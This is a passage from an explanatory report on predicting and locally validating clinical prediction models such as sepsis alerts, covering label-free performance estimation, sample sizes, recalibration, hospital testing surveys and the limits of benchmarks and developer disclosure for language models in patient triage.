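|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.05 | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| 0.60 and 0.10 | 0.540 | 0.040 |
| 0.60 and 0.30 | 0.420 | 0.120 |
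| 0.30 and 0.05 | 0.285 | 0.035 |
| 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.270 | 0.070 |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| Total | 2.180 | 0.330 |

The result is 2.18 / 2.51, or 0.87. For four patients with risks of 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, the totals are 1.30 and 0.80, so the result is 1.30 / 2.10, or 0.62. The average risk is similar in the two groups (26% and 23%), but the risks in the second group are much closer together.

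Suppose a brief reports an AUROC of 0.85 and the hospital calculates a model-based c-statistic of 0.62. Even if every predicted risk is right, the model will rank this hospital's patients poorly because they are too similar. Adjusting the predicted risks to fit local outcomes wouldn't change the ranking. The hospital would know, before checking any outcomes, that it probably needs a model with different inputs.

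The AUROC can exceed 0.62, however, if the predicted risks are too close together. If the model predicts 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 for patients whose true risks are 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, the expected AUROC is 0.87, because the model ranks the patients correctly and their true risks differ more than it predicts. But at new sites, predicted risks are usually too extreme, which lowers the expected AUROC. At a calibration slope of 0.59, the median that Gulati and colleagues found in distantly related populations, the expected AUROC for the first four patients is 0.75 instead of 0.87.

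A high model-based c-statistic is therefore weak evidence that a model will work. The toy model's is 0.67 at both hospital A and hospital B, because their patients have the same inputs, but its actual AUROC is 0.67 at A and 0.54 at B.

### Estimates from the model's confidence

Predicted risks can also replace outcomes in a full table of alerts. If the alert threshold is 0.25, the patients with risks of 0.30 and 0.60 set off alerts. The expected number of correct alerts is 0.30 + 0.60, or 0.90 out of two, so the expected PPV is 45%. The two patients without alerts add 0.15 expected cases, for a total of 1.05, so the expected sensitivity is 0.90 / 1.05, or 86%.

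The simplest version of this idea uses the model's average confidence to estimate its accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its own prediction, so a patient with a predicted risk of 0.05 gets a prediction of "no sepsis" with a confidence of 0.95. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, this estimate is neither too high nor too low on average. The main assumption is that the model is well calibrated among the target's patients, which the hospital can't confirm without outcomes.

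Modern neural networks are usually overconfident, so their average confidence makes them look too accurate. Garg and colleagues proposed a method called average thresholded confidence, which uses confidence without treating it as a probability:

1. The developer measures the model's accuracy on source cases that it did not use for training. Suppose this is 80%.
2. The developer finds the confidence level that 80% of these cases exceed. Suppose this is 0.70.
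3. The hospital runs the model on its own cases and counts how many exceed 0.70. If 65% do, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

The hospital needs only one number from the developer, the confidence level of 0.70, which would fit on any model card. The method assumes that the share of cases with confidence above this level equals the model's accuracy in the target, as it does in the source. Garg and colleagues prove that this assumption holds in a simple example with one reliable and one misleading input, provided that only the misleading input's link to the outcome changes. If the reliable input also has a narrower range in the target, the estimate is too high.

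In tests on images and text, the average error was between 0.4 and 5.8 percentage points on most datasets. It was much larger when the target contained unfamiliar kinds of the same objects, such as dog breeds that were not in the training data. On four image datasets of this kind, the version of the method that usually did best was off by 7 to 18 points. These datasets break the overlap condition, so a hospital should not rely on the estimate if it has kinds of patients that were missing from the developer's data.

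### Rare outcomes and better calibration

For a sepsis alert, even a perfect estimate of accuracy would be of little use. In the Boston table, the alert was right for 867 of 1,000 patients, but a system that never raised an alert would have been right for 967. The hospital needs estimates of PPV and sensitivity instead.

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, offer a method that can estimate any measure based on the table of alerts. It corrects the model's calibration for the target's case-mix before it uses the predicted risks:

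1. The analyst gives each source case an inverse-odds weight, estimated with a classifier that learns to tell source inputs from target inputs.
2. The analyst uses the weighted source cases, with their outcomes, to learn what each score means for patients like those in the target. A score of 0.30 might turn out to mean a risk of 20%.
3. The analyst converts the target's scores into risks in this way and adds them up as in the four-patient example.

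The team tested this on US census data with 959 combinations of dataset and model. They trained the models on data from 2015, fitted the estimation methods on data from 2016, and estimated performance for batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. The table gives the average errors as multiples of the standard error, which measures chance variation between batches. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. The F1 score combines PPV and sensitivity.

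| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing has changed | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Predicted risks, calibrated on the source | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Reweighted source cases | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Predicted risks, calibrated for the target's case-mix | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Chance alone would produce an error of about 0.8 even if a model's true performance never changed, so the last method's error is close to the lowest possible. Average thresholded confidence was worse than assuming no change for both AUROC and F1 score. Garg and colleagues designed it to estimate accuracy, and a hospital should not use this basic version to estimate other metrics.

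This test was easier than moving to a new hospital would be, because the models stayed in the same state and only two or three years passed. Białek and colleagues say the method may fail if there is an outcome-relationship shift or if the target has cases unlike any in the source. They also say it needs a lot of source data with outcomes and works best with few inputs. The hospital can't supply those data itself, so the developer would again have to share records or do the calculation.

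Estimates also tend to be worst when performance changes a lot, which is when a warning would be most useful. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) compares methods on simple models in which only a few inputs had shifted. Earlier methods' power to detect large changes in performance was about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 for the method the paper proposes.

### Tests on medical images

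In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods on three public collections of chest X-rays. They trained each model on one collection to detect a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, then estimated how well it would do on the other two. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on new images from the same collection and about 5 points on images from the other collections.

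Estimates of the PPV varied much more. Adding up the predicted risks failed badly, probably because the models were poorly calibrated. The best method was a version of average thresholded confidence with two confidence levels. The developer chooses the first level so that the share of alerts above it equals the PPV in the source data, and the second so that the share of non-alerts above it equals the share that are truly negative. The hospital then applies both levels to its own scores to estimate how many of its alerts and non-alerts are correct. A developer could easily publish both levels.

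The team then created two kinds of shift. In one, they added white bars to the training images, mostly those showing fluid, so that the model learned to rely on the bars. When they reversed the link between bars and fluid in the test images, the estimates fell along with actual performance but stayed too high, because the model was still too confident about images where the bars misled it.

In the other experiment, they changed how common fluid was, from 38% of images to anything between 5% and 95%. All the methods struggled, especially with measures such as the PPV that depend on the outcome rate. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and its average score is 0.85 for correct alerts and 0.74 for false ones. The figures are then:

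| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Images with fluid | 38% | 5% |
| Actual PPV | 83% | 30% |
| Average score among alerts | 0.83 | 0.77 |

In the source, the average score of the alerts equals the PPV. In the target, most alerts are false, but false alerts also have fairly high scores, so the average falls only to 77%, although the true PPV is 30%. A hospital that knows its outcome rate can catch this error by calculating the PPV from that rate and the documented sensitivity and specificity. The calculation gives the correct PPV here because only the outcome rate has changed.

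Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that a model trained on few positive cases also tends to be overconfident when it predicts the common result and underconfident when it predicts the rare one. A single correction for all predictions can get the overall accuracy right but widen the difference between the two groups. Their tool, MOVAL, therefore corrects each group separately and combines several measures of confidence. In their tests on real-world classification tasks, its estimation error was 43% lower than that of earlier methods. The developer can fit the corrections once and supply them with the model, so the hospital doesn't need any source records.

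It is unclear how far this improvement carries over to other models. Flühmann and colleagues also tried separate corrections in early experiments on their X-ray models and saw no conclusive benefit. Li and colleagues mainly studied differences in how equipment produces images, so their results are weaker evidence about differences in patients or treatment. Kivimäki and colleagues compared methods on artificial data and found that the best choice was "heavily case-dependent". A hospital therefore can't assume that the method with the best published results will work best for its own alert.

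### Accuracy on the line

Some forecasts use a pattern across many models instead of one model's confidence. When researchers test many models in the same two places, they often find that accuracy in the target rises with accuracy in the source along a nearly straight line, a pattern they call accuracy on the line. Suppose models with 80%, 84% and 90% accuracy in the source have 65%, 71% and 80% in the target. The line through these points gives a forecast of 74% in the target for a new model with 86% in the source.

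Drawing the line requires measuring the other models' accuracy in the target setting, which takes outcomes. One way around this is to measure how often pairs of models agree, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. If agreement and accuracy follow the same line, the agreement rates are enough to draw it. But Roschewitz (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, points out that methods comparing several models often require substantial extra training and don't suit a user who has only the final model. The paper mentions one team that trained dozens of models to relate agreement to accuracy. A hospital that has bought one sepsis alert can't do this, though a vendor might be able to.

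The line can also slope downward. Zech and colleagues trained five pneumonia models on differently balanced data, and the correlation between the models' AUROCs in the pooled test and in Indiana is −0.97. A developer who had seen only models that followed the usual pattern would have recommended the one that performed worst in Indiana.

A line fitted on some targets may not fit others. Garg and colleagues used altered pictures of familiar kinds of animals to fit a line relating accuracy to the change in a model's average confidence. They then used the line to forecast accuracy on unfamiliar kinds. It reduced the average error from 24 to 13 percentage points, but average thresholded confidence, which needed no line, had an error of 10 points.

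### Choosing a method

No method that uses only inputs and scores can distinguish hospital A from hospital B. The table therefore lists an outcome-relationship shift as a possible failure for every method except one. That method can partly detect the shift if the target's averages are split by outcome.

| Method | Data needed | Assumption | Typical error | Failure it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
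| Matching summary statistics | Hospital's averages; developer's full records | Source patients, once reweighted, resemble the hospital's | AUROC wrong by 0.01 to 0.04 in simulations | Different correlations between inputs; outcome-relationship shift if the averages are not split by outcome |
| Model-based c-statistic | Predicted risks for local patients | Predicted risks are right | None at hospital A; 0.13 too high at hospital B | Risks that are too extreme; outcome-relationship shift |
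| Adding up predicted risks | Predicted risks for local patients | Predicted risks are right | About one standard error on census data after calibration; very large for the PPV on X-rays | Poor local calibration; outcome-relationship shift |
| Average thresholded confidence | Local scores; one confidence level from the developer | Confidence tracks accuracy as in the source | 0.4 to 5.8 points of accuracy on most datasets; 7 to 18 with unfamiliar kinds of object | Confident mistakes on new kinds of case; outcome-relationship shift |
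| Calibrating for local case-mix | Local inputs and scores; developer's records with outcomes | Only the case-mix differs, and the source covers every kind of local case | About one standard error on census data | Outcome-relationship shift |
| Accuracy on the line | Many models tested in both places, or their agreements | The new model and the new site follow the same line | 13 points with a related method on unfamiliar kinds of animal | Shortcuts that reverse the line; outcome-relationship shift |

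## Testing the model on local outcomes

Hospitals A and B can find out which of them should use the alert by checking which of their patients develop sepsis. If each runs the toy model on 400 patients, about 200 at each will have the marker and set off an alert. About 40 of those alerts will be correct at hospital A and about 16 at hospital B, a difference large enough that chance alone would rarely hide it.

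Riley and colleagues set out five steps for a test like this: obtain a suitable dataset, run the model on it, measure the model's performance, assess whether the model would be useful, and report the results. A hospital also has to decide how to act on the results, and it may need to correct the predicted risks before using the model.

### What to settle before the test

A hospital can reject a model from its documentation, without testing it, if the model relies on inputs the hospital doesn't record, if it predicts the wrong outcome, or if its PPV would fall below the hospital's minimum standard even if it caught every case. If the model passes these checks, the documentation helps the hospital plan the test.

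The hospital should define the outcome before seeing the results, because otherwise it could choose the definition that makes the model look best. Using the developer's definition makes the local results comparable with the documented ones. If the hospital's own staff use a different definition, it should count cases under both. Dutta and colleagues found that the definition also affected how much warning the sepsis alert gave.

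Riley and colleagues recommend checking the data against questions from PROBAST, a tool for judging the quality of prediction studies. These include whether staff determined the outcome in the same way for every patient and without knowing the model's inputs, and whether the outcome definition excludes those inputs. The last condition is hard to meet for sepsis because antibiotic orders can be both an input and part of the definition, so a hospital may have to count only the scores from before the first antibiotic order.

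The hospital should also talk to clinicians and patients about candidate thresholds, then write down those thresholds and the groups it will check. It can use the documents to find groups in which the model did badly or which the developer never tested. The list of groups should be short. If the hospital compares 20 groups and the model works equally well in all of them, about one will still look significantly different by chance at the 5% level.

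### How many patients the test needs

Suppose a hospital expects the alert to catch 60% of sepsis cases and wants to know the true figure to within 10 percentage points. With 95% confidence, the number of cases it needs is:

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) / 0.1² = 92.2, or 93 cases

Only patients with sepsis count towards this number, so the size of the test depends on how common sepsis is. Sepsis occurred in 2.2% to 7.1% of encounters at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. The hospital would need about 4,200 encounters at the lower rate and 1,300 at the higher one. Halving the margin to five points would require four times as many encounters.

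If its results were like Boston's, the hospital would need about 2,800 stays, with 400 alerts, to collect 93 cases. It could then estimate the PPV of 14.5% to within about 3.5 points, which is enough to show that at least one alert in ten is correct, and the AUROC of 0.86 to within about 0.04.

Measuring calibration usually takes more cases than measuring the AUROC. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) plan a new test of the ISARIC 4C model for COVID-19. They need 347 patients to estimate the AUROC to within 0.05, but 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate, to estimate the calibration slope to within 0.15. The test has to be large enough for the measure that needs the most patients. Their calculation uses previously published figures for the AUROC, the outcome rate and the spread of predicted risks, so a developer that publishes these makes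 the local test easier to plan.

A common rule of thumb is to test a model on at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. To show why small tests mislead, Riley and colleagues simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Across these tests, the estimated frequency of deterioration among patients with a predicted risk of 90% ranged from about 60% to 100%. A hospital with one of the more misleading samples would have adjusted a model that needed no correction.

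The plan also has to allow for missing data. If 5% of patients will lack an input or an outcome, the required sample rises from 949 patients to 999. The allowance can be much larger for sepsis. If 30% of patients who develop sepsis have no usable score beforehand, as at Michigan, a hospital needs 133 sepsis cases to get 93 with scores.

### Small hospitals and rare groups

A rural hospital that admits 1,000 patients a year, 2.2% of whom develop sepsis, sees 22 cases a year. It would need more than four years to collect 93 cases, and by then its treatments, its records software or the model would probably have changed.

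Large hospitals have the same problem with small groups of patients. If a group makes up 5% of patients and has the same sepsis rate of 2.2%, a test needs about 85,000 encounters to include 93 sepsis cases from that group. The 4,200 encounters that are enough for the whole hospital would include only about five of the group's cases. If the alert catches three of those five, its true sensitivity in that group could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

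One remedy is to combine data from several hospitals, as Riley and colleagues suggest. Five rural hospitals of this size would have 110 cases a year between them. But the combined result is an average, which can hide large differences between hospitals, even within one network. Pooling therefore makes most sense for hospitals with the same software, similar patients and similar routines. Each hospital should still check its own results in case they are far from the average.

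A small hospital can also start with an estimate based on what others have found, called a prior, and correct it with its own data. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier results as a prior to plan the size of a test, but relies on the new data alone once they are collected. A hospital with 22 cases a year may have to combine its own data with the earlier results.

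Take the AUROC of Epic's first model. It averaged 0.65 in the nine network hospitals that Patel and colleagues list, and the standard deviation for a tenth hospital is 0.073. Suppose the rural hospital finds an AUROC of 0.75 in its first year. With only 22 cases, this figure has a standard error of 0.052 and a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.85. The usual way to combine two estimates is to weight each by one over its squared standard deviation:

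- weight of the other hospitals' results: 1 / 0.073² = 188
- weight of the local result: 1 / 0.052² = 370

The local result gets 370/558 of the total weight, or 66%. The combined estimate is 0.34 × 0.65 + 0.66 × 0.75, or 0.72, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.80. With 93 local cases instead of 22, the local result would get about 89% of the weight, and the prior would have little effect on the estimate.

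The hospital should choose the spread of its prior as carefully as the centre. If it used Epic's brief instead and read 0.76 to 0.83 as a confidence interval, the standard deviation would be only 0.018. The prior would then get 89% of the weight and the combined estimate would be 0.79, so the hospital's own test would barely change the result. A prior for one new hospital should be as wide as a prediction interval, and wider still if the hospital is unlike the ones already tested.

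### Running the model silently

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) suggests testing the model first on past records and then in silent mode, with the scores hidden from staff until the outcomes are known.

Testing on past records is quick, but it can make the model look better than it is if the records include laboratory results that arrived after the moment of prediction. A silent run avoids this because it uses only the data available at that moment. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends a silent run between tests on past data and use at the bedside, partly because it also tests whether the data feed works and whether the model fits into staff's work.

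A local test can overrate a model if the staff who judge patients have seen its output. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports an audit at Stanford that compared Epic's end-of-life index with a model built there. Both predict death within about a year, and doctors use such predictions to decide whom to ask about their wishes for care. Stanford's model was already in use, and one of the doctors who judged patients for the audit occasionally looked at its flag first. On general wards, Stanford's model flagged 69% of the patients whom doctors judged to be at high risk, while Epic's flagged 20%. Some of that gap may come from doctors agreeing with a flag they had seen.

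Waiting to see who died would have taken a year or more, so the audit team also needed a substitute for the outcome. They asked doctors whether they would be surprised if the patient died within one year, or within two years for primary care patients. The answers are a weak substitute for actual deaths. In earlier studies, doctors answering the same kind of question identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who died within a year. On general wards, doctors picked out 2.5 times as many patients as Epic's index predicted would die. Many patients whose deaths wouldn't surprise a doctor survive the year, so this gap doesn't show that the index underestimates deaths.

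Sepsis is easier in this respect because most cases appear within days of admission. The hospital still has to apply its definition of sepsis to every patient, including those who never set off an alert. If it reviews only the alerts, it can calculate the PPV but can't count the missed cases.

### Reading the results

A model can pass two standard checks and fail a third. Riley and colleagues used data from 38,642 patients to test a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its AUROC was 0.81 and there were 1.01 deaths for every one predicted, which both look excellent, but its calibration slope was only 0.72.

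Riley and colleagues draw a calibration plot, a smooth curve of observed frequency against predicted risk, to find where the errors are. The curve shows that the predictions were good up to about 15% and too high above 20%. Many researchers instead divide patients into ten equal groups and plot one point for each. Nine of the ten groups here had predicted risks below 20%, so that method would have hidden most of the problem.

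Whether such an error matters depends on the threshold, the risk at which doctors act. They are unlikely to treat a patient differently because the risk of death is 40% rather than 60%. If they act at a risk of 5% or 10%, where calibration was very good, the model is still useful, and its net benefit was higher than that of treating everybody. Riley and colleagues' second example, a model of breast cancer recurrence, had a calibration slope close to 1, but 27% more women had a recurrence than it predicted. At any threshold below 38%, it was no better than treating everybody.

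If the model triggers alerts, the hospital should tabulate the correct, false and missed alerts and calculate the net benefit at each candidate threshold. It can't copy the threshold from another site, since the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied widely between health systems. Riley and colleagues consider sensitivity and specificity less relevant than net benefit, but a ward manager still needs to know how many alerts to expect on each shift.

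The hospital then repeats the table for the groups on its list. At Stanford, neither model's performance differed by sex, but both identified fewer of the high-risk patients among Hispanic men whose recorded race was "Other". Clinicians surveyed by Lu and colleagues named poor demographic data as a main barrier to routine audits. If many patients' ethnicity is recorded incorrectly, the results can hide a real difference between groups.

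### Recalibration and refitting

If the model ranks patients well but the predicted risks are wrong, the hospital can correct the risks without touching the rest of the model. The usual correction is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of corrected risk = α + β × log-odds of predicted risk

Here α is the intercept and β is the slope. Changing the intercept while keeping the slope at 1 multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Changing the slope as well pulls extreme predictions towards the middle or pushes them further apart.

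Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients who fall into three groups. The last two columns give the number of cases predicted after each correction:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Cases predicted | Cases that occur | Intercept changed | Intercept and slope changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 680 | 40 | 40 | 21 | 40 |
| 20% | 180 | 36 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 140 | 70 | 28 | 47 | 28 |
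| Total | 1,000 | 146 | 88 | 88 | 88 |

The model predicts 146 cases, but only 88 occur. Lowering the intercept roughly halves everyone's odds and corrects the total. However, the predictions are then too low for the first group and too high for the third, because the original predictions were too extreme.

With a slope of 0.5, the correction takes the square root of the predicted odds and divides the result by four. A predicted risk of 50% has odds of 1, which become 1/4, a risk of 20%. A predicted risk of 20% has odds of 1/4. The square root is 1/2, and a quarter of that is 1/8, a risk of 11%. The corrected risks predict the right number of cases in all three groups.

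The corrections change which patients set off an alert. If staff want to act at a risk of 15%, the original model raises 320 alerts, of which 48 are correct, and the net benefit is zero. After either correction, only the third group sets off alerts, and the net benefit is about 8 per 1,000. If staff will act only at 25%, correcting the intercept alone leaves the third group with a predicted risk of 34%, so the alerts continue, although the true risk is 20% and the net benefit is about −9 per 1,000. Correcting the slope as well stops these alerts.

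A hospital with few cases should usually change only the intercept, because it can estimate one number more reliably than two. The intercept is also often the larger part of the problem, as in the cardiovascular models that Gulati and colleagues tested. Whatever the hospital changes, it should check the result on later patients, since the corrected risks will fit the patients used to correct them even if they don't fit others.

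Neither correction improves the AUROC. If the AUROC is poor because the model's weights are wrong for this hospital, the hospital can refit the model by estimating the weights again from local records. Refitting takes far more data than either correction. The rural hospital would need 35 years to collect the 35,000 encounters that Epic recommends for its second sepsis model.

Refitting also can't help if the inputs carry little information. At hospital B, patients with the marker have a risk of 8% and the others 6%. Recalibration would correct the predicted risk for both groups and stop the alerts, because both risks are below the 10% threshold. That is the right decision for B, but the hospital needs a model with other inputs to find its sepsis cases early.

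### Deciding, and deciding when to stop testing

The decision is easy if the whole confidence interval for net benefit lies above or below zero. If the interval includes zero, the hospital must either act on what it knows or extend the silent run. Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose choosing by the value of information, the net benefit a hospital can expect to gain by learning more before it decides.

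Suppose a hospital believes it is equally likely to resemble hospital A, where the alert's net benefit is 56 per 1,000 patients, or hospital B, where it is −11. If it switches the alert on without a test, its expected net benefit is the average, 22.5. With a perfect test, it would switch the alert on only if it resembled hospital A, and its expected net benefit would be 28. The test can therefore add at most 5.5 per 1,000 patients, which is equivalent to finding five or six more cases with no extra false alerts.

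For a health system with 50,000 patients a year, that comes to 275 cases a year, which easily justifies a test. The rural hospital would gain the equivalent of five or six cases a year, but much of the work of a test, such as writing the code for the outcome, is about the same for both.

Deciding whether to use a model can also take fewer patients than measuring its performance precisely. In Sadatsafavi and colleagues' example, again a model of deterioration in COVID-19 patients, the value-of-information method required a considerably smaller sample than estimating calibration precisely did. A hospital that only has to decide whether to turn the model on can sometimes stop testing early, unless it also wants to show the predicted risks to doctors and patients.

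### Recurring local validation

Youssef and colleagues argue that every site should test a model before using it and repeat the test regularly, because patients, treatments and records change. Software companies already monitor and retrain their models this way.

Their case is strongest for models whose inputs depend on how a hospital works. They write that if a model that predicts readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible, given how much patients and care differ between them. They see Epic's decision to let hospitals tune its sepsis model as an implicit move towards this view.

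They also propose that local tests replace external validation, but their argument for this is weaker. A small hospital needs results from other sites to set a prior and to decide which models are worth testing. Riley and colleagues also see validation as a continual process, but they argue that good results in many different settings make a model more likely to work in an untested one.

Repeated tests don't solve the shortage of cases either. With 22 cases a year, the rural hospital can estimate a sensitivity of 60% only to within about 20 points, so it could easily miss a fall to 45%. Frequent testing also raises the chance of a false alarm, which might lead a hospital to retrain a model that was working. If a hospital tests four times a year and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one that year is about 19%. Once staff act on the alerts, they also change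 the outcomes, so later tests no longer measure the same thing as the silent run. *From bedside to bench* also calls for repeated validation but warns that testing a tool already in use presents additional challenges.

Local testing also takes staff time. Youssef and colleagues give no figures for this, but the Stanford audit took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. That is about three weeks' work for one person, at a hospital with its own data scientists. Ten such audits a year would fill more than half of a full-time job. The clinicians there named poor demographic data and lack of access to data as main barriers to doing such audits routinely. A hospital without analysts would have to pay someone else to do the work or rely on its vendor, which has an interest in the result.

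### How many hospitals test their models

In 2024, 82% of US hospitals that used predictive AI reported checking at least a few of their models for accuracy on local data, according to a national survey analysed in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The share that had checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that had checked all or most for bias rose from 44% to 57%.

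These appear to be the latest national figures on testing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses the 2025 survey and reports that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI, but it doesn't cover local testing.

In 2024, 41% of independent hospitals had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals that belong to a larger system. The gap has widened since 2023, when the figures were 44% and 66%. Among critical access hospitals, which are remote and have fewer than 25 beds, the share was 59% in both years. Healthcare Dive reported from the 2023 data that hospitals with high operating margins were also more likely to test, and described a "growing digital divide".

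The survey probably overstates how many hospitals know how well a model works on their own patients. About half of the hospitals responded, usually through the head of information technology, and 15% of those using predictive AI didn't know whether anyone had checked its accuracy. The question also covered data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes because of a test at another site in its system. Hospitals weren't asked how many cases they tested, so one that checked an alert against 20 cases of sepsis would count the same as one that used 400.

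## General-purpose models

Hospitals also use generative AI, often large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text. The same model can answer a patient's question, summarise a record or write code.

Suppose a hospital wants to put a language model on its website to tell patients what their symptoms might mean and where to go for help. The developer's documents give its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. The hospital wants to forecast from these scores how well the model will advise its patients. This differs from forecasting a sepsis alert in four ways:

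- The developer usually keeps most details of the training data secret.
- Even full disclosure would not describe a single source population. A sepsis model learns from patients with known outcomes. A language model learns from web pages, licensed text, users' conversations and text that hired workers or other models have written.
- The hospital changes the system. It writes standing instructions, known as a system prompt, and may connect the model to tools such as an appointment calendar. It may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the hospital's own examples.
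- The provider may update or replace the model while the hospital is using it.

### The benchmark as the source

A deployer can still state the two formal conditions for a forecast by treating the benchmark, not the training data, as the source. The inputs are everything the model receives, including the system prompt and the conversation so far, and the outcome is whether the response succeeds. Overlap then means that the benchmark includes every kind of request the patients send. The absence of outcome-relationship shift means that the model is as likely to succeed with a given kind of request on the website as in the benchmark.

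In one respect this is easier than forecasting sepsis, where patients with the same inputs can have different risks because of unrecorded differences in frailty. A language model's responses depend only on its version, settings and input, so when these are the same, the range of responses will be the same anywhere. But patients' messages are rarely identical to benchmark questions, so the hospital has to group requests by kind, and requests of the same kind can still differ in difficulty.

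For example, suppose 80% of the benchmark questions describe the symptoms clearly and 20% are vague. The model answers 95% of the clear questions correctly and 60% of the vague ones, so its documented accuracy is 88%. If 70% of the hospital's patients write vague messages, the forecast is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60%, or about 71%. The hospital can estimate the share of vague messages from old correspondence without knowing any diagnoses, but it can't tell from the documents whether its patients' vague messages are as easy to answer as the benchmark's.

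The training data still matter because they may contain the benchmark questions, in which case the model may have memorised the answers. Suppose a quarter of the questions were in the training data and the model got all of them right. With an overall score of 88%, its accuracy on the rest would be (88 − 25) / 75, or 84%. If half the questions were in the training data, it would be (88 − 50) / 50, or 76%. If the developer published the overlap, deployers could calculate this lower limit on the model's accuracy on unseen questions. Training examples that closely resemble the benchmark questions can also inflate a score. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) warns that a model may pass a test of understanding other people's minds by matching patterns from similar training examples, and then do worse in new situations.

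### What developers disclose

No major developer adequately discloses this overlap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall probably comes from a stricter test, since 55 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies also stopped publishing things they had disclosed before. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024.

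The table gives the share of indicators satisfied on the topics that matter most for a forecast:

| Topic | Average of 13 | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the training data came from | 31% | 25% | 33% | 8% | 100% |
| Size, languages and subjects of the training data, and access to them | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Capabilities and tests of them | 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
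| Risks and tests of them | 32% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Amount and kinds of use | 25% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Products, users and benefits | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% | 86% |
| Safeguards for deployers to use | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Developers disclose a lot about how to use a model responsibly but little about its training data or how people use it. Usage data could partly make up for the missing information on training. If a developer published the kinds of medical questions people ask and how often the answers were right, a hospital could compare those people with its own patients.

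Twelve of the 13 companies published benchmark scores for their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. If a model scores lower than published on a hospital's own test, the hospital can't tell without those prompts whether the cause is its patients' questions or the way it prompted the model.

Every company publishes a log of changes, but at least six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclose no protocol for naming and retiring versions. A deployer may therefore struggle to tell whether the documented results come from the version it is using. If the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the deployer can keep its own copy and decide when to change it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta release their weights but still score below average, so open weights don't guarantee good documentation.

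IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and still sell models. Companies that sell mainly to businesses generally score higher, and Stanford CRFM reports that the four such companies satisfied about five times as many indicators on training data, computing and other inputs as the rest. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the model, so a hospital may have to choose between a well-documented model and one with better benchmark results. They also describe the companies' main models as of May 2025, and newer models have since replaced those.

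### From the model's answer to the patient's decision

Even an accurate benchmark score can be a poor forecast if it measures the wrong outcome. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, argue that results in use differ from benchmark results mainly because of assumptions that nobody has written down. They divide these into two types:

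- Task assumptions are about the conversation, such as who writes the questions and whether all the information arrives in one message. A deployer can test them with sample conversations.
- Outcome assumptions are about what happens as a result, such as whether a patient follows the advice. Testing them takes data on people's decisions or health.

Their main example is a randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2026) of the kind of service the hospital is planning. Experienced doctors wrote and reviewed the medical cases. Given a complete case in a single prompt, language models identified the condition 95% of the time and the right course of action, such as self-care or going to hospital, 56% of the time. Members of the public who worked through cases in conversation with a model identified the condition 34% of the time and the right course of action 44% of the time, which was no better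 than people did without a model.

Raman and colleagues break the fall from 95% to 34% into steps by relaxing one assumption at a time:

| Who writes the questions | Form | Whose answer counts | Condition identified | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | One message | Model's | 95% | – |
| Patients | One message | Model's | 83% | 12 |
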